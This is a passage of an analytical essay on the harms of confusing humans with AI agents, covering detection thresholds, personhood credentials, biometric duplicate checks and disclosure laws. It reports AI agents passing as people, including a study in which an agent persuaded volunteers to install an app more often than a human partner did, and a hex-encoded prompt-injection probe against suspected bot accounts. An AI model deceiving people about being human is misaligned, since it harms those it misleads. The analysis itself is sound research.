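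The commission may be right that no single member suffered much, and Gilbert may also be right that the forum did. If 100,000 readers each become slightly less willing to take a stranger's story seriously, none of them has a complaint worth pursuing, but people with true stories are taken less seriously. In the comments under the Retraction Watch article, for example, one reader described a close-knit Reddit group for an old video game and had no doubt that its members were human. Another replied that Reddit was "basically 95% bots" and advised checking some of the members. Agents that pass as people can therefore lead to false accusations later, even on forums where they have never posted.

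A real influence campaign could do more damage than the Zurich experiment, because its organisers would have no reason to review each comment for harm or to reveal themselves afterwards. The harm is also hard to measure, because researchers can count only the accounts a platform has caught, and people may read a comment without changing their minds.

### Fraud

People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Complaints that referred to AI accounted for $893 million of that, or about 4%, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. There were 22,364 of these complaints, with an average loss of about $40,000. People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

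The $893 million does not measure what AI agents gained by posing as people. It depends on victims mentioning AI, and it can include cases in which a human criminal used a cloned voice or a faked video. It also leaves out people who never discovered that AI was involved, and many victims don't know that they are being cheated at all. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% had been unaware of the scam. The harm from such fraud can go beyond money, and the FBI referred 38 of these victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

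Romance scams are the clearest example of the gap between the AI use that victims report and what criminals actually do. Victims reported losing $929 million to these scams in 2025, of which only $19 million, or 2%, had a confirmed link to AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Yet in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) found that AI was already routine in one type of romance scam, in which criminals win a victim's trust over weeks and then push a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams. All 34 of those interviewed after mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

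The scammers mostly used AI to translate, polish or draft messages that a person then sent. Nobody reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people, and insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. A victim who believed there was a human at the other end would have been right and still lost the money, so better detection of agents would not have prevented those losses. The harm from mistaking an agent for a human includes only the harm the agent does beyond what a human would have done in its place.

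That extra harm could be large. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a person and an AI agent they believed was also a person. Both partners followed an agenda adapted from real scams, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the human about four (18%). Volunteers also trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages.

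The human partners had only six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than investing savings. The result shows that an agent can earn the trust of a stranger who isn't expecting a machine, but not how much money agents have stolen this way.

In *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026), the security company Malwarebytes describes accounts that flirt with strangers on X to sell adult content. A developer sent one account an instruction to reply with the word "Pineapple", written in hexadecimal code, which represents text as numbers, and the account did so. This suggests that a language model wrote the reply, although a person could also have decoded the message. The test doesn't show what the accounts' customers lost.

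### People mistaken for machines

When a survey panel mistakes a person for a bot, that person loses a payment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that some apparent survey bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. A panel may be right to exclude them if they lied about where they live. But it would still be a mistake to call them bots, and the same signs could count against an honest immigrant who is eligible for the survey.

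One lost payment is trivial, but a worker's total loss depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose members of a panel each take 1,000 surveys a year at £0.75, and every survey rejects 2.4% of its human respondents. If the errors fall at random, each member loses about £18 of £750. If the tests instead reject the same 2.4% of members every time because of how those members write or move a mouse, they lose all £750 and everyone else loses nothing. The false positive rate and the panel's combined loss are the same in both cases.

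Rejections can also limit a worker's future work. Gordon and colleagues recruited participants with high approval ratings, which reflect whether earlier researchers found their answers reliable. A worker whose rating falls after being wrongly flagged could lose access to later surveys as well as lose the payment for the first one.

People can also suspect a whole dataset. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested, based on patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their studies on Prolific. Another researcher, Chetverikov, then showed that those patterns could not establish this, as *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges. Such a false alarm can make other scientists doubt sound results and honest participants, even if no one loses a payment.

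Being mistaken for a bot does more harm when more of a person's life depends on the account or service. Someone who loses a social media account may also lose contacts, photographs and customers. A shadowban is especially hard to challenge, because the account's owner may think that people have stopped replying. Someone who is rejected by a CAPTCHA or liveness check at a bank, an employer's payroll system or a public service may have no other website to use.

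A student or employee accused of using AI has to show that they didn't, which is difficult unless they kept drafts, notes or a record of edits. A detector's score gives them little to rebut, since it doesn't point to a copied source as a plagiarism report would. A teacher can at least hold a hearing, but an employer who suspects that a cover letter was written with AI can reject it without saying why, so the applicant never learns of the suspicion. When detectors are less accurate for some groups of writers, people in those groups are likely to be accused repeatedly.

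In an argument online, calling someone a bot gives everyone else a reason to ignore them. The accuser risks almost nothing, even if the accusation is false, and the accused can't easily disprove it without revealing who they are. This matters most for people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone describing abuse or a mistake at work.

### How to choose a threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that a visitor, account or text comes from a machine, $C_h$ the cost of acting against a human, and $C_a$ the cost of admitting an agent. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_h$, because it does harm only if there is a human. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_a$. Acting is better when

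$$p\,C_a > (1-p)\,C_h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_h}{C_h + C_a}.$$

If wrongly suspending a person is 19 times as bad as missing an agent, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The figures in the table are examples, and only the ratio between them affects the threshold.

| Decision | Cost of acting against a human | Cost of admitting an agent | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survey panel discards an answer but still pays for it | 1 | 20 | 5% |
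| A ticket shop refuses a buyer when an agent would take four scarce tickets | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| A ticket shop refuses a buyer when an agent would take one scarce ticket | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A social network suspends an account | 19 | 1 | 95% |

A survey panel can tolerate many false positives if it separates the decision to discard an answer from the decision to punish someone. In a poll of 1,600 respondents of whom 1% are agents, the earlier classifier, which catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of humans, would flag about 15 agents and 32 people. Discarding all 47 answers and buying replacements at £0.75 each would cost about £35. Refusing to pay the 32 people, or expelling them from the panel, would be much harsher and would need a much higher threshold. If the flagged people differ from the rest, discarding their answers also makes the poll represent their views less well.

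For the ticket shop, the harm from admitting an agent depends on what it buys and whether the event will sell out. If there are seats to spare, an agent that buys one doesn't keep anyone else from getting a seat, and the shop has no reason to block it. If tickets are scarce and a reseller's agent buys four, four fans may miss out or pay more. An assistant buying one ticket for its user does no such harm, even when tickets are scarce. A limit of one ticket per customer would also reduce the harm from missing a reseller's agent, so the shop could safely use a higher threshold. One could argue for a lower threshold in a sale that will sell out, since a ticket refused to one fan by mistake can still go to another.

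A social network usually loses little by missing one spam account, while a person who is wrongly suspended can lose years of contacts. Missing an account does more harm if it belongs to a coordinated campaign or is defrauding people. A network could therefore reasonably act against a suspected romance scam at a lower probability than it would against an account that posts too many advertisements.

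These thresholds apply to the probability that an account is a machine, not to a detector's score. A flag from the earlier classifier multiplies the odds by 47.5. A flagged account therefore reaches the 19-to-1 odds that justify a suspension only if the odds before the flag were at least 0.4 to 1, meaning at least 29% of accounts are machines. If only 5% are, a flagged account has a 71% chance of being a machine, and the network should not suspend it on that evidence alone.

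The organisation that sets the threshold is often not the one harmed by its mistakes. A ticket shop receives the same price from a reseller as from a fan, so it may tolerate agents that do serious harm to other customers. A platform loses little advertising revenue when it suspends one person, even if that person loses a lot. A panel that earns money for every completed survey may prefer not to check thoroughly for agents. Each could apply the formula correctly to its own losses and still choose a threshold that is bad for everyone else.

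### Milder responses and appeals

The threshold depends on the response as well as the evidence. An extra check takes most people a little time, so a site can ask for one at a probability too low to justify a suspension. If a response prevents only part of the harm, $C_a$ in the formula is the part it prevents.

Suppose that missing an agent does 1 unit of harm and wrongly suspending a person does 19, or 2 if an appeal soon restores the account. An extra check stops 80% of agents, causes each person 0.05 units of harm through annoyance, and suspends anyone who fails it. Reviewers restore the accounts of 80% of the people who appeal, but agents' owners also appeal, and 5% of agents get back in.

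| Response | Average cost to a human | Harm prevented if it is an agent | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend with no appeal | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Suspend, and half the people appeal | 12.2 | 0.95 | 93% |
| Suspend, and everyone appeals | 5.4 | 0.95 | 85% |
| Extra check that 10% of people fail | 1.95 | 0.8 | 71% |
| Extra check that 1% of people fail | 0.24 | 0.8 | 23% |

A check is therefore mild only if nearly everyone can pass it. If 10% of people fail, the account with a 71% chance of being a machine barely qualifies for a check. A site should also offer people who are more likely to fail another way to pass, or use a separate threshold for them if it can identify them without invading their privacy.

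If a good check is available, the network should also suspend fewer accounts outright. Compared with the easier check in the table, immediate suspension prevents only 0.2 more harm if the account is an agent but causes 18.76 more if it is a person. The network should therefore skip the check only when it is about 99% sure the account is an agent.

Appeals reduce the harm from a false positive, but only for people who know about the decision, understand how to challenge it and can wait. In the table, an appeal that half the people use barely changes the threshold. Someone whose shop depends on an account may lose a month's income before getting it back, so the speed of the decision can matter as much as its fairness. Reviewers also need evidence that the original detector didn't use, because they will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes if they only look at the same score.

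The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some of these protections. A platform that suspends an account generally has to explain why, including how it used automated tools. All but small platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. The duty to give reasons doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform that mistakes a person for a spam bot might believe it owes them no explanation.

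Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, which can show how often they report using automation. The statements don't record whether a decision was right, so they can't be used to count how many accounts treated as fake belonged to real people.

Appeal figures help, but they are easy to misread. If a platform suspends 10,000 accounts as bots, 500 owners appeal and 200 win, the platform could say that it reversed 2% of its suspensions, and a critic could say that 40% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is the share of suspensions that were mistakes. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of mistakes could be anywhere from 200 to 9,700, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,500 suspensions. Some of the owners who didn't appeal may be bot operators who knew they would lose, and others may be people who gave up. The platform could estimate the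 number of mistakes by having reviewers investigate a random sample of the suspensions that weren't appealed.

### Can the costs go on one scale?

One objection to the formula is that it compares harms that have no common unit, such as a student's lost degree, a reader's slight loss of trust and a pollster's wasted money. Calling one mistake "19 times as bad" as another makes a guess look like a measurement. Adding up the harms also allows a small benefit to many people to outweigh the ruin of one. If a stricter filter saved a million users a second of irritation each, the total might justify wrongly closing somebody's business account, which many people would find unfair.

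Any threshold for acting on a suspicion compares the harm of the two mistakes, even if nobody states the comparison. Acting only when the probability of an agent is above $t$ treats a wrongful action as $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a missed agent. A university that accuses students at 50% treats the two as equally bad, and one that waits for 99% treats a false accusation as 99 times as bad. Leaving the ratio unstated makes the judgement harder for the people affected to dispute.

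The ratio does not have to be exact. If reasonable people consider a wrongful suspension anywhere from 5 to 50 times as bad as a missed agent, their thresholds for suspending an account range from 83% to 98%. They would all agree not to suspend an account with a 71% chance of being a machine, and would disagree only about accounts within that range.

This answers the complaint about measurement better than the complaint about fairness, because a few people may still bear most of the total cost, even if it is lower. An organisation can set limits to protect them, for example by capping the false positive rate for every group of users, requiring a human decision before anyone loses a degree or a livelihood, and compensating people for wrongful suspensions. It can then choose the threshold with the lowest total cost within those limits. Compensation also makes the organisation pay for its own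 false positives, which gives it a reason to reduce them.

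## Whether personhood credentials would make fewer mistakes

A site that accepted personhood credentials wouldn't have to guess from mouse movements or writing style, but it could still mistake a person without a credential for a bot, or an agent with a borrowed one for a person. The earlier classifier had a 2% false positive rate, so a site that required credentials would turn away fewer people only if more than 98% of its human visitors had one. No existing credential comes close to that coverage. *Clear Human Web* (2026) reports that World, which scans people's irises, has verified about 18 million people by its own count, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

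### How a credential works

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to build such a system:

1. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It can use an identity document, a measurement of the body such as an iris scan, or the word of people it already trusts.
2. The applicant gets a pair of matching numbers, called keys. The private key stays secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The issuer can record that somebody has used a certain passport to enrol without recording which key that person added.
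3. When a site asks for proof, the person's device shows that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one.
4. The device also gives the site a pseudonym, a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site.

Step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. It works like a screened-off gate that a million different keys can open. If someone goes behind the screen and comes out on the far side of the gate, a guard knows that they have one of the keys, but not which one. A zero-knowledge proof does this mathematically, and someone without a valid key has practically no chance of producing a proof that the site accepts.

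The pseudonym comes from a formula such as

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{secret}, \text{site}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If someone tries to open a second account, the site sees the same pseudonym again. Two sites that compare their records find only unrelated codes, even if the issuer helps them. They may still be able to recognise the person by other means, such as a browser fingerprint or a reused email address.

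Credentials also have to expire or require a fresh check from time to time. Otherwise a stolen or sold one could work indefinitely.

### What a missing credential means

Because so few people have credentials, most sites could only make them optional and would have to decide how to treat visitors without one. The table assumes that 10% of agents carry a borrowed credential.

| Humans who have a credential | Humans turned away if the site requires one | Agents among visitors without one, if 1% of all visitors are agents | The same, if 50% are agents |
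|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.8% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 48% | 99% |

So few people currently have a World credential that not having one is almost no evidence that a visitor is an AI agent. Even if 90% of people had one, 11 out of 12 visitors without one would still be human on a site where agents are rare.

People may still draw the wrong conclusion about accounts without a credential. Adler and colleagues expect operators with nothing to hide to voluntarily link their agents to a credential, which would make the remaining agents look suspicious. They acknowledge that people who choose not to verify themselves could face similar suspicion, and that others might discount their posts or even label them disinformation.

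A credential could be more useful for giving people a second chance to prove they are human after a detector flags them. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who can no longer speak fluently and makes phone calls with an AI version of his own voice. Companies that screen out AI voices to stop scams keep flagging him, and he struggles to prove he is a real person. Someone who browses through a VPN or navigates by keyboard could have the same problem on a website.

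Suppose the earlier classifier lets flagged visitors in if they show a credential. If 90% of people and 10% of flagged agents can show one, the false positive rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, but the false negative rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. That trade may suit a shop but not a survey panel. If only 0.2% of people had a credential, the false positive rate would hardly change.

### People who can't enrol or lose their credential

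About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. An issuer that relied on documents would exclude roughly one person in ten worldwide. The share would probably be lower among a website's visitors, because many people without documents may also be offline, but it could be much higher on a site that serves refugees.

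Losing a phone could also lock someone out. An issuer that protects privacy by not recording who holds which credential can't easily tell which one to cancel or replace. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, security questions and short expiry dates, or getting a new credential from a different issuer. If credentials expired every month, someone who lost one would wait at most a month to renew it, but everyone would have to renew monthly.

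Enrolling again to replace a lost credential may not work if the issuer uses biometrics. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that never deletes anyone from its list of enrolled people, so someone who returns for a replacement fails the duplicate check. The check would correctly detect the earlier enrollment, but the person would still have no credential. An issuer could make replacement easier, but then some people would claim to have lost a credential to get a second one.

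Credentials can also make a site's other mistakes worse. At present, someone who loses an account because a detector mistook them for a bot can often open another, but a site that uses credentials could recognise their pseudonym and refuse it. Adler and colleagues consider this kind of refusal a benefit when it keeps out abusers, but note that it could also affect harmless users who broke a rule by accident. A site that adopts credentials therefore needs a better appeals process than one that doesn't.

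Laws can limit how much people lose by not having a credential. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, to open an account. A similar rule for personhood credentials would require important services to offer another way to get access. That would help honest people who have no credential, although agents could try to use it too.

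### People wrongly rejected as duplicates

An issuer that uses biometrics has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is $m$, and the comparisons are independent, a newcomer wrongly matches at least one of $N$ people with probability

$$1-(1-m)^N.$$

Even with a false match rate of one in a million, an issuer with a million people enrolled would wrongly reject 63% of newcomers, compared with 0.1% if only 1,000 people were enrolled.

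Iris recognition can do much better than that. In a 2018 test by NIST, the US standards agency, the most accurate system searched a list of 160,000 people, wrongly matching one in 1,000 people who weren't on it and failing to recognise one in 150 who were. By the formula, the first rate corresponds to about one false match per 160 million comparisons. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, compared 632,500 iris images from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East with one another and found a false-match rate below one in 200 billion.

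| False match rate per comparison | Newcomers wrongly rejected with 1 million enrolled | With 18 million enrolled | With 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 1 in 160 million (implied by NIST's test) | 0.6% | 11% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 200 billion (Daugman's upper limit) | 0.0005% | 0.009% | 0.5% |

The middle row shows what would happen if an issuer kept the same threshold as its list grew. A stricter threshold would reject fewer newcomers but miss more people who enrolled twice. Daugman's false match rate is low enough for a list of 18 million, but it doesn't show how many duplicates the same threshold would miss.

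The number of people wrongly rejected grows with the square of enrolment, because each applicant is compared with everyone already enrolled. It is about $mN^2/2$, where $m$ is the false match rate per comparison and $N$ is the number of people enrolled. At one false match in 200 billion comparisons, enrolling 18 million people would produce about 800 wrongful rejections, and enrolling a billion would produce about 2.5 million. Each of those people would need to show that they were not the person they matched, which could be difficult if the issuer had deliberately kept no names.

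Checking for duplicates by face is much less accurate. Wang, Wu and Zhang tested a publicly available 2018 face recognition model on web photographs of celebrities. At its original threshold, the model wrongly flagged 83% of newcomers as duplicates with only 1,645 people enrolled. The formula predicted 98%, so it can overestimate the share of newcomers wrongly flagged when comparisons are not independent.

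No threshold tested kept both kinds of mistake low. Any threshold strict enough for a million people would have missed more than 60% of attempts to enrol twice. A newer model and controlled photographs would probably do better. World uses the iris to check for duplicates and the face only to confirm later that the right person is using a credential. The face check compares one face with one stored image, so its error rate doesn't rise as more people enrol.

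### People who enrol twice

Someone who evades the duplicate check gets a second credential, which they can give to an agent. When NIST tested iris systems with one stored image per person, some missed fewer than 1.5% of the people they should have recognised among 1.6 million. Using both eyes halved that rate.

Those rates are for people who aren't trying to evade recognition. Wang, Wu and Zhang tested how simple disguises might affect a face system, using images of 98 people who had changed their expression, turned their head or covered part of their face. At a fairly lenient threshold, the system missed 1.8% of 3,273 attempts to enrol again. Covering the eyes or hair raised this to about 6%, and turning the head by 90 degrees raised it to 46%, although staff at an enrolment station would notice such a turn. But the formula suggests that, at that lenient threshold, the issuer would also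 wrongly reject nearly 10% of honest newcomers, even with only 1,000 people enrolled.

A cheat can also keep trying. An issuer can't simply limit each person to three attempts, because it can't tell whether someone has been there before until they match the list. Wang, Wu and Zhang therefore propose having staff supervise enrolment and limit attempts.

Even with perfect recognition, one person could get two credentials by starting two enrolments at the same time. The issuer would compare both scans with the existing list, correctly find no match for either, and issue both credentials. Wang, Wu and Zhang prevent this by cancelling any enrolment during which the list changes. An honest person may therefore have to try again because a stranger enrolled at the same time.

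Identity documents avoid the problem of similar faces but have other weaknesses. Someone with two nationalities may have two passports, and an issuer that accepts photographs of documents may accept stolen or fake ones. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a breach that exposed an enormous number of such images. Some passports and identity cards carry a chip with cryptographically signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph. The breach also supports using personhood credentials, since a site can't leak ID scans it never collects.

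### Credentials for sale

Buying a credential may be easier than enrolling twice. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relays a report that fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had registered with them. Worldcoin, now called World, denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. More recently, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts advertised for as little as $0.50, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. An advertisement doesn't prove that a buyer would receive a working account, so neither price is a reliable estimate of what a credential costs.

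A credential's price determines how much protection it gives. Westwood calculated that 52 agents would have been enough to reverse the lead in any of the seven election polls. If every panel member needed a credential, 52 credentials would cost $1,560 at $30 each and $26 at $0.50 each. The higher price might deter someone who only wants to collect survey payments, but probably not someone who wants to influence an election. A buyer can also use the same credential on many sites, so a $30 credential that opens an account on each of 100 sites adds only 30 cents to the cost of each account.

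Lending is harder to prevent than selling, because the real owner can still pass any later check. World's Face Auth feature compares a live selfie with the image taken at enrolment. It could stop a buyer who never meets the seller again, but not one who pays the seller to take a selfie whenever the check requires one. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them to AI systems. They expect this mainly on sites that let one credential open unlimited accounts. A limit of one account gives people a reason not to lend a credential for a site they want to use themselves, but not for a site that doesn't interest them.

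Even so, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts on a site that allows one per person has to find 10,000 people willing to cooperate, or steal or buy that many credentials. An operator who gets past a detector once, by contrast, can usually repeat the method until someone notices. Credentials may therefore let through many individual agents and still prevent the largest campaigns.

### Agents that use a credential with permission

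The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a developer toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID, the credential World issues, to what World calls a "human-backed agent". The toolkit works with a payment system for agents developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare. World later expanded it so that individuals could link agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw to their World IDs themselves, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*.

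This produces a false negative if the site learns only that the visitor has a valid credential and concludes that a human is present. If the site also learns that the visitor is an agent acting for a verified person, it has made no mistake. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that people should delegate authority to agents explicitly and that those agents should be identifiable as AI, which would let sites distinguish a person from an agent acting for one.

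Explicit delegation also lets a site apply one limit to all of a person's agents. A ticket shop could limit each person to two tickets, however many agents they sent. Adler and colleagues give the example of a seller using several agents to create false demand in an auction. If each agent had to show a proof linked to the same pseudonym, the site could see that they had the same owner without learning who the owner was.

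But people can still ignore the official method and quietly hand a verified account to an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that a dating service could look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. The service would then depend on a behavioural detector again, with its own false positives. For example, it might flag a nurse who works nights and uses the app during the day and evening.

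### Where credentials stand in late 2026

World is the largest test of the idea so far. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity builds its scanner, the Orb. According to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the images into an iris code, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

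World's count of 18 million verified people suggests that it has roughly tripled in size since July 2024, when it announced 6 million sign-ups. In October 2026 it made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many people have the credential.

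The same month, World offered Zoom's business customers a version for video calls. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the first partners include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds, and that World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm had bought World's digital currency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. World also announced products for banks and other financial companies, but no bank had publicly signed up. World has had an agreement with the dating app Tinder since April.

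Governments could reach far more people, because they already issue passports and driving licences. Adler and colleagues recommend building on these documents. They cite British Columbia, Canada, which was already issuing a similar credential in 2024, and the European Union's work on digital identity wallets. An ordinary digital identity card could not replace a personhood credential. Estonia's, for example, lets people sign contracts online but is not meant to hide who signed them.

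*Clear Human Web* proposes that people who hold an identity document could vouch for the browser or program they use, without the site learning anything else about them. It describes the general personhood credential proposed by Adler and colleagues as a framework that has not been deployed. There is therefore no field evidence on how a system with many competing issuers would affect how often humans are mistaken for AI agents, or agents for humans.

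### What regulators and critics object to

Regulators have mostly objected to how World collects data and obtains consent. Torpey lists several of their decisions:

| Place | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | May 2025 | The High Court ordered it to delete biometric data, because it had used its digital currency to induce people to consent |
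| Philippines | October 2025 | The privacy commission ordered it to stop, because such payments were "undue influence" |

Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project. Some governments had lifted their restrictions by 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. None of the decisions in the table concerns how often the system mistakes one person for another, but paying people to enrol may also affect how often this happens, because someone who gets a credential only for the money has little reason not to sell it.

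The privacy objection applies to some extent to any biometric issuer. World can delete a person's photographs, but it still needs some record of their iris to recognise them if they come back. Tools for Humanity originally ran the server that compared each new iris code with all earlier ones, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of part of World's white paper. World has since published a method that splits the codes among several computers. Wang, Wu and Zhang note that its guarantees depend on the computers following the protocol and most of their operators being honest.

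Other critics object to the power this gives one organisation. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) attacks a venture-backed, for-profit company for building an identity system for everyone. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* notes that the founders also hope to support global democratic processes and a universal basic income. If they succeeded, someone wrongly rejected as a duplicate could lose a vote and an income as well as a social media account. Torpey points out that Altman also leads a company whose video tools make convincing fakes easier to produce.

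Adler and colleagues acknowledge many of these dangers. They want issuers to store as little data as possible, publish some of their software and submit to audits. They also want several issuers, so that nobody depends on one company or government. Several of the coauthors work at OpenAI, and the group thanks an employee of Tools for Humanity for his help, but they say the paper does not endorse World ID.

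Having several issuers would also reduce false positives. If each of three issuers independently excluded 10% of people, only 0.1% would be unable to get a credential from any of them. In practice, exclusions overlap, because someone without a birth certificate may also have trouble getting a passport. An iris scanner would probably help that person more than a second issuer that asks for documents. But with three issuers, a dishonest person could get three credentials, and someone looking to buy one would have three times as many to choose from.

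Anonymity is harder to guarantee. The mathematics can stop a site from learning who someone is, but people who don't understand it may still be afraid to speak freely. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, or a site could trick people into uploading their identity documents by pretending their credentials need renewal. Adler and colleagues would keep credentials optional for basic services, but an employee whose employer has installed an Orb in the office could find it hard to refuse one.

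### One account per person, or a person at the keyboard

Since a credential limits accounts but doesn't show who is using them, its value depends on the setting.

| Setting | Is a limit per person enough? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial or giveaway | Yes | People sell their turn |
| Sale of scarce tickets | Mostly | A reseller borrows other people's credentials |
| Public consultation or online vote | Mostly | Someone buys votes or comments |
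| Paid survey | No | A member lets an agent answer |
| Dating or friendship | No | An agent writes the messages |
| Online exam | No | An agent, or another person, answers the questions |
| Video call | No | The face on screen changes after the check |

A personhood credential would stop one person from secretly answering a survey 50 times to swing the result, but it would not stop 50 people from each letting an agent answer for them to earn the payment. The second problem usually does less damage.

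Credentials might prevent fewer romance scams than their advocates hope. A limit on accounts would make it harder for one criminal to run hundreds of profiles. But the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied hold many trafficked workers, and the people running the compounds could force each worker to enrol. Every profile would then have a real person's credential, even if another person or an AI wrote the messages.

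World's Zoom product goes further than a credential alone by trying to show that the right person is present. Torpey explains that it compares the image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge. World promotes the product by citing an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which all the other participants were deepfakes. The comparison could have helped there, because a criminal's deepfake of a colleague would not match the criminal's own Orb scan.

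However, one successful check keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. The badge therefore shows that a matching person used the account within that period, not that the face now on the screen is real. More frequent checks would shorten the period, but they would also give honest people more chances to fail because of bad lighting or a poor connection. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing someone, a person checked every working day for a month would have about a one in five chance of failing at least once.

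## What disclosure rules can and cannot fix

Disclosure rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, whereas personhood credentials require people to prove that they are human. People who see a clear notice mostly believe it, so a rule can prevent many cases of mistaking an AI agent for a human when a known company runs the agent and complies. It does much less about operators who hide, and it gives people no way to prove they are human when others mistake them for AI.

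### What the main rules require

The European Union's AI Act has one of the broadest rules. Article 50(1) applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 took effect on time, with one narrow exception. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks to their output, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

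The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the disclosure duty to AI agents. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict when the agent will deal with a person, the agent should identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with one. It also has to identify itself when someone asks what it is. Neither a line in the terms of service nor a watermark that only software can read is enough.

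California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot escapes liability. The AI comments on r/changemyview would probably have fallen outside this law, because their purpose was to change opinions, not to sell something or win votes. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have gone further by requiring bots, including those using generative AI, to disclose that they are bots before any interaction, according to Legiplex's summary. The bill stalled in committee that August.

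California passed a law on companion chatbots, *SB 243* (2025), and most of its duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists the law's exclusions, including customer service bots, business tools and video game characters that can discuss only the game. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the law as one of a growing number of such laws and notes that it lets individuals sue.

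China's rules focus more on content than on conversation. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports that since September 2025 China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, audio, video and images. It penalises people who remove the labels and people who label human work as AI-generated. The second penalty covers one kind of false positive, which the other rules in the table do not.

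| Rule | Who has to disclose | When | What a violation can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
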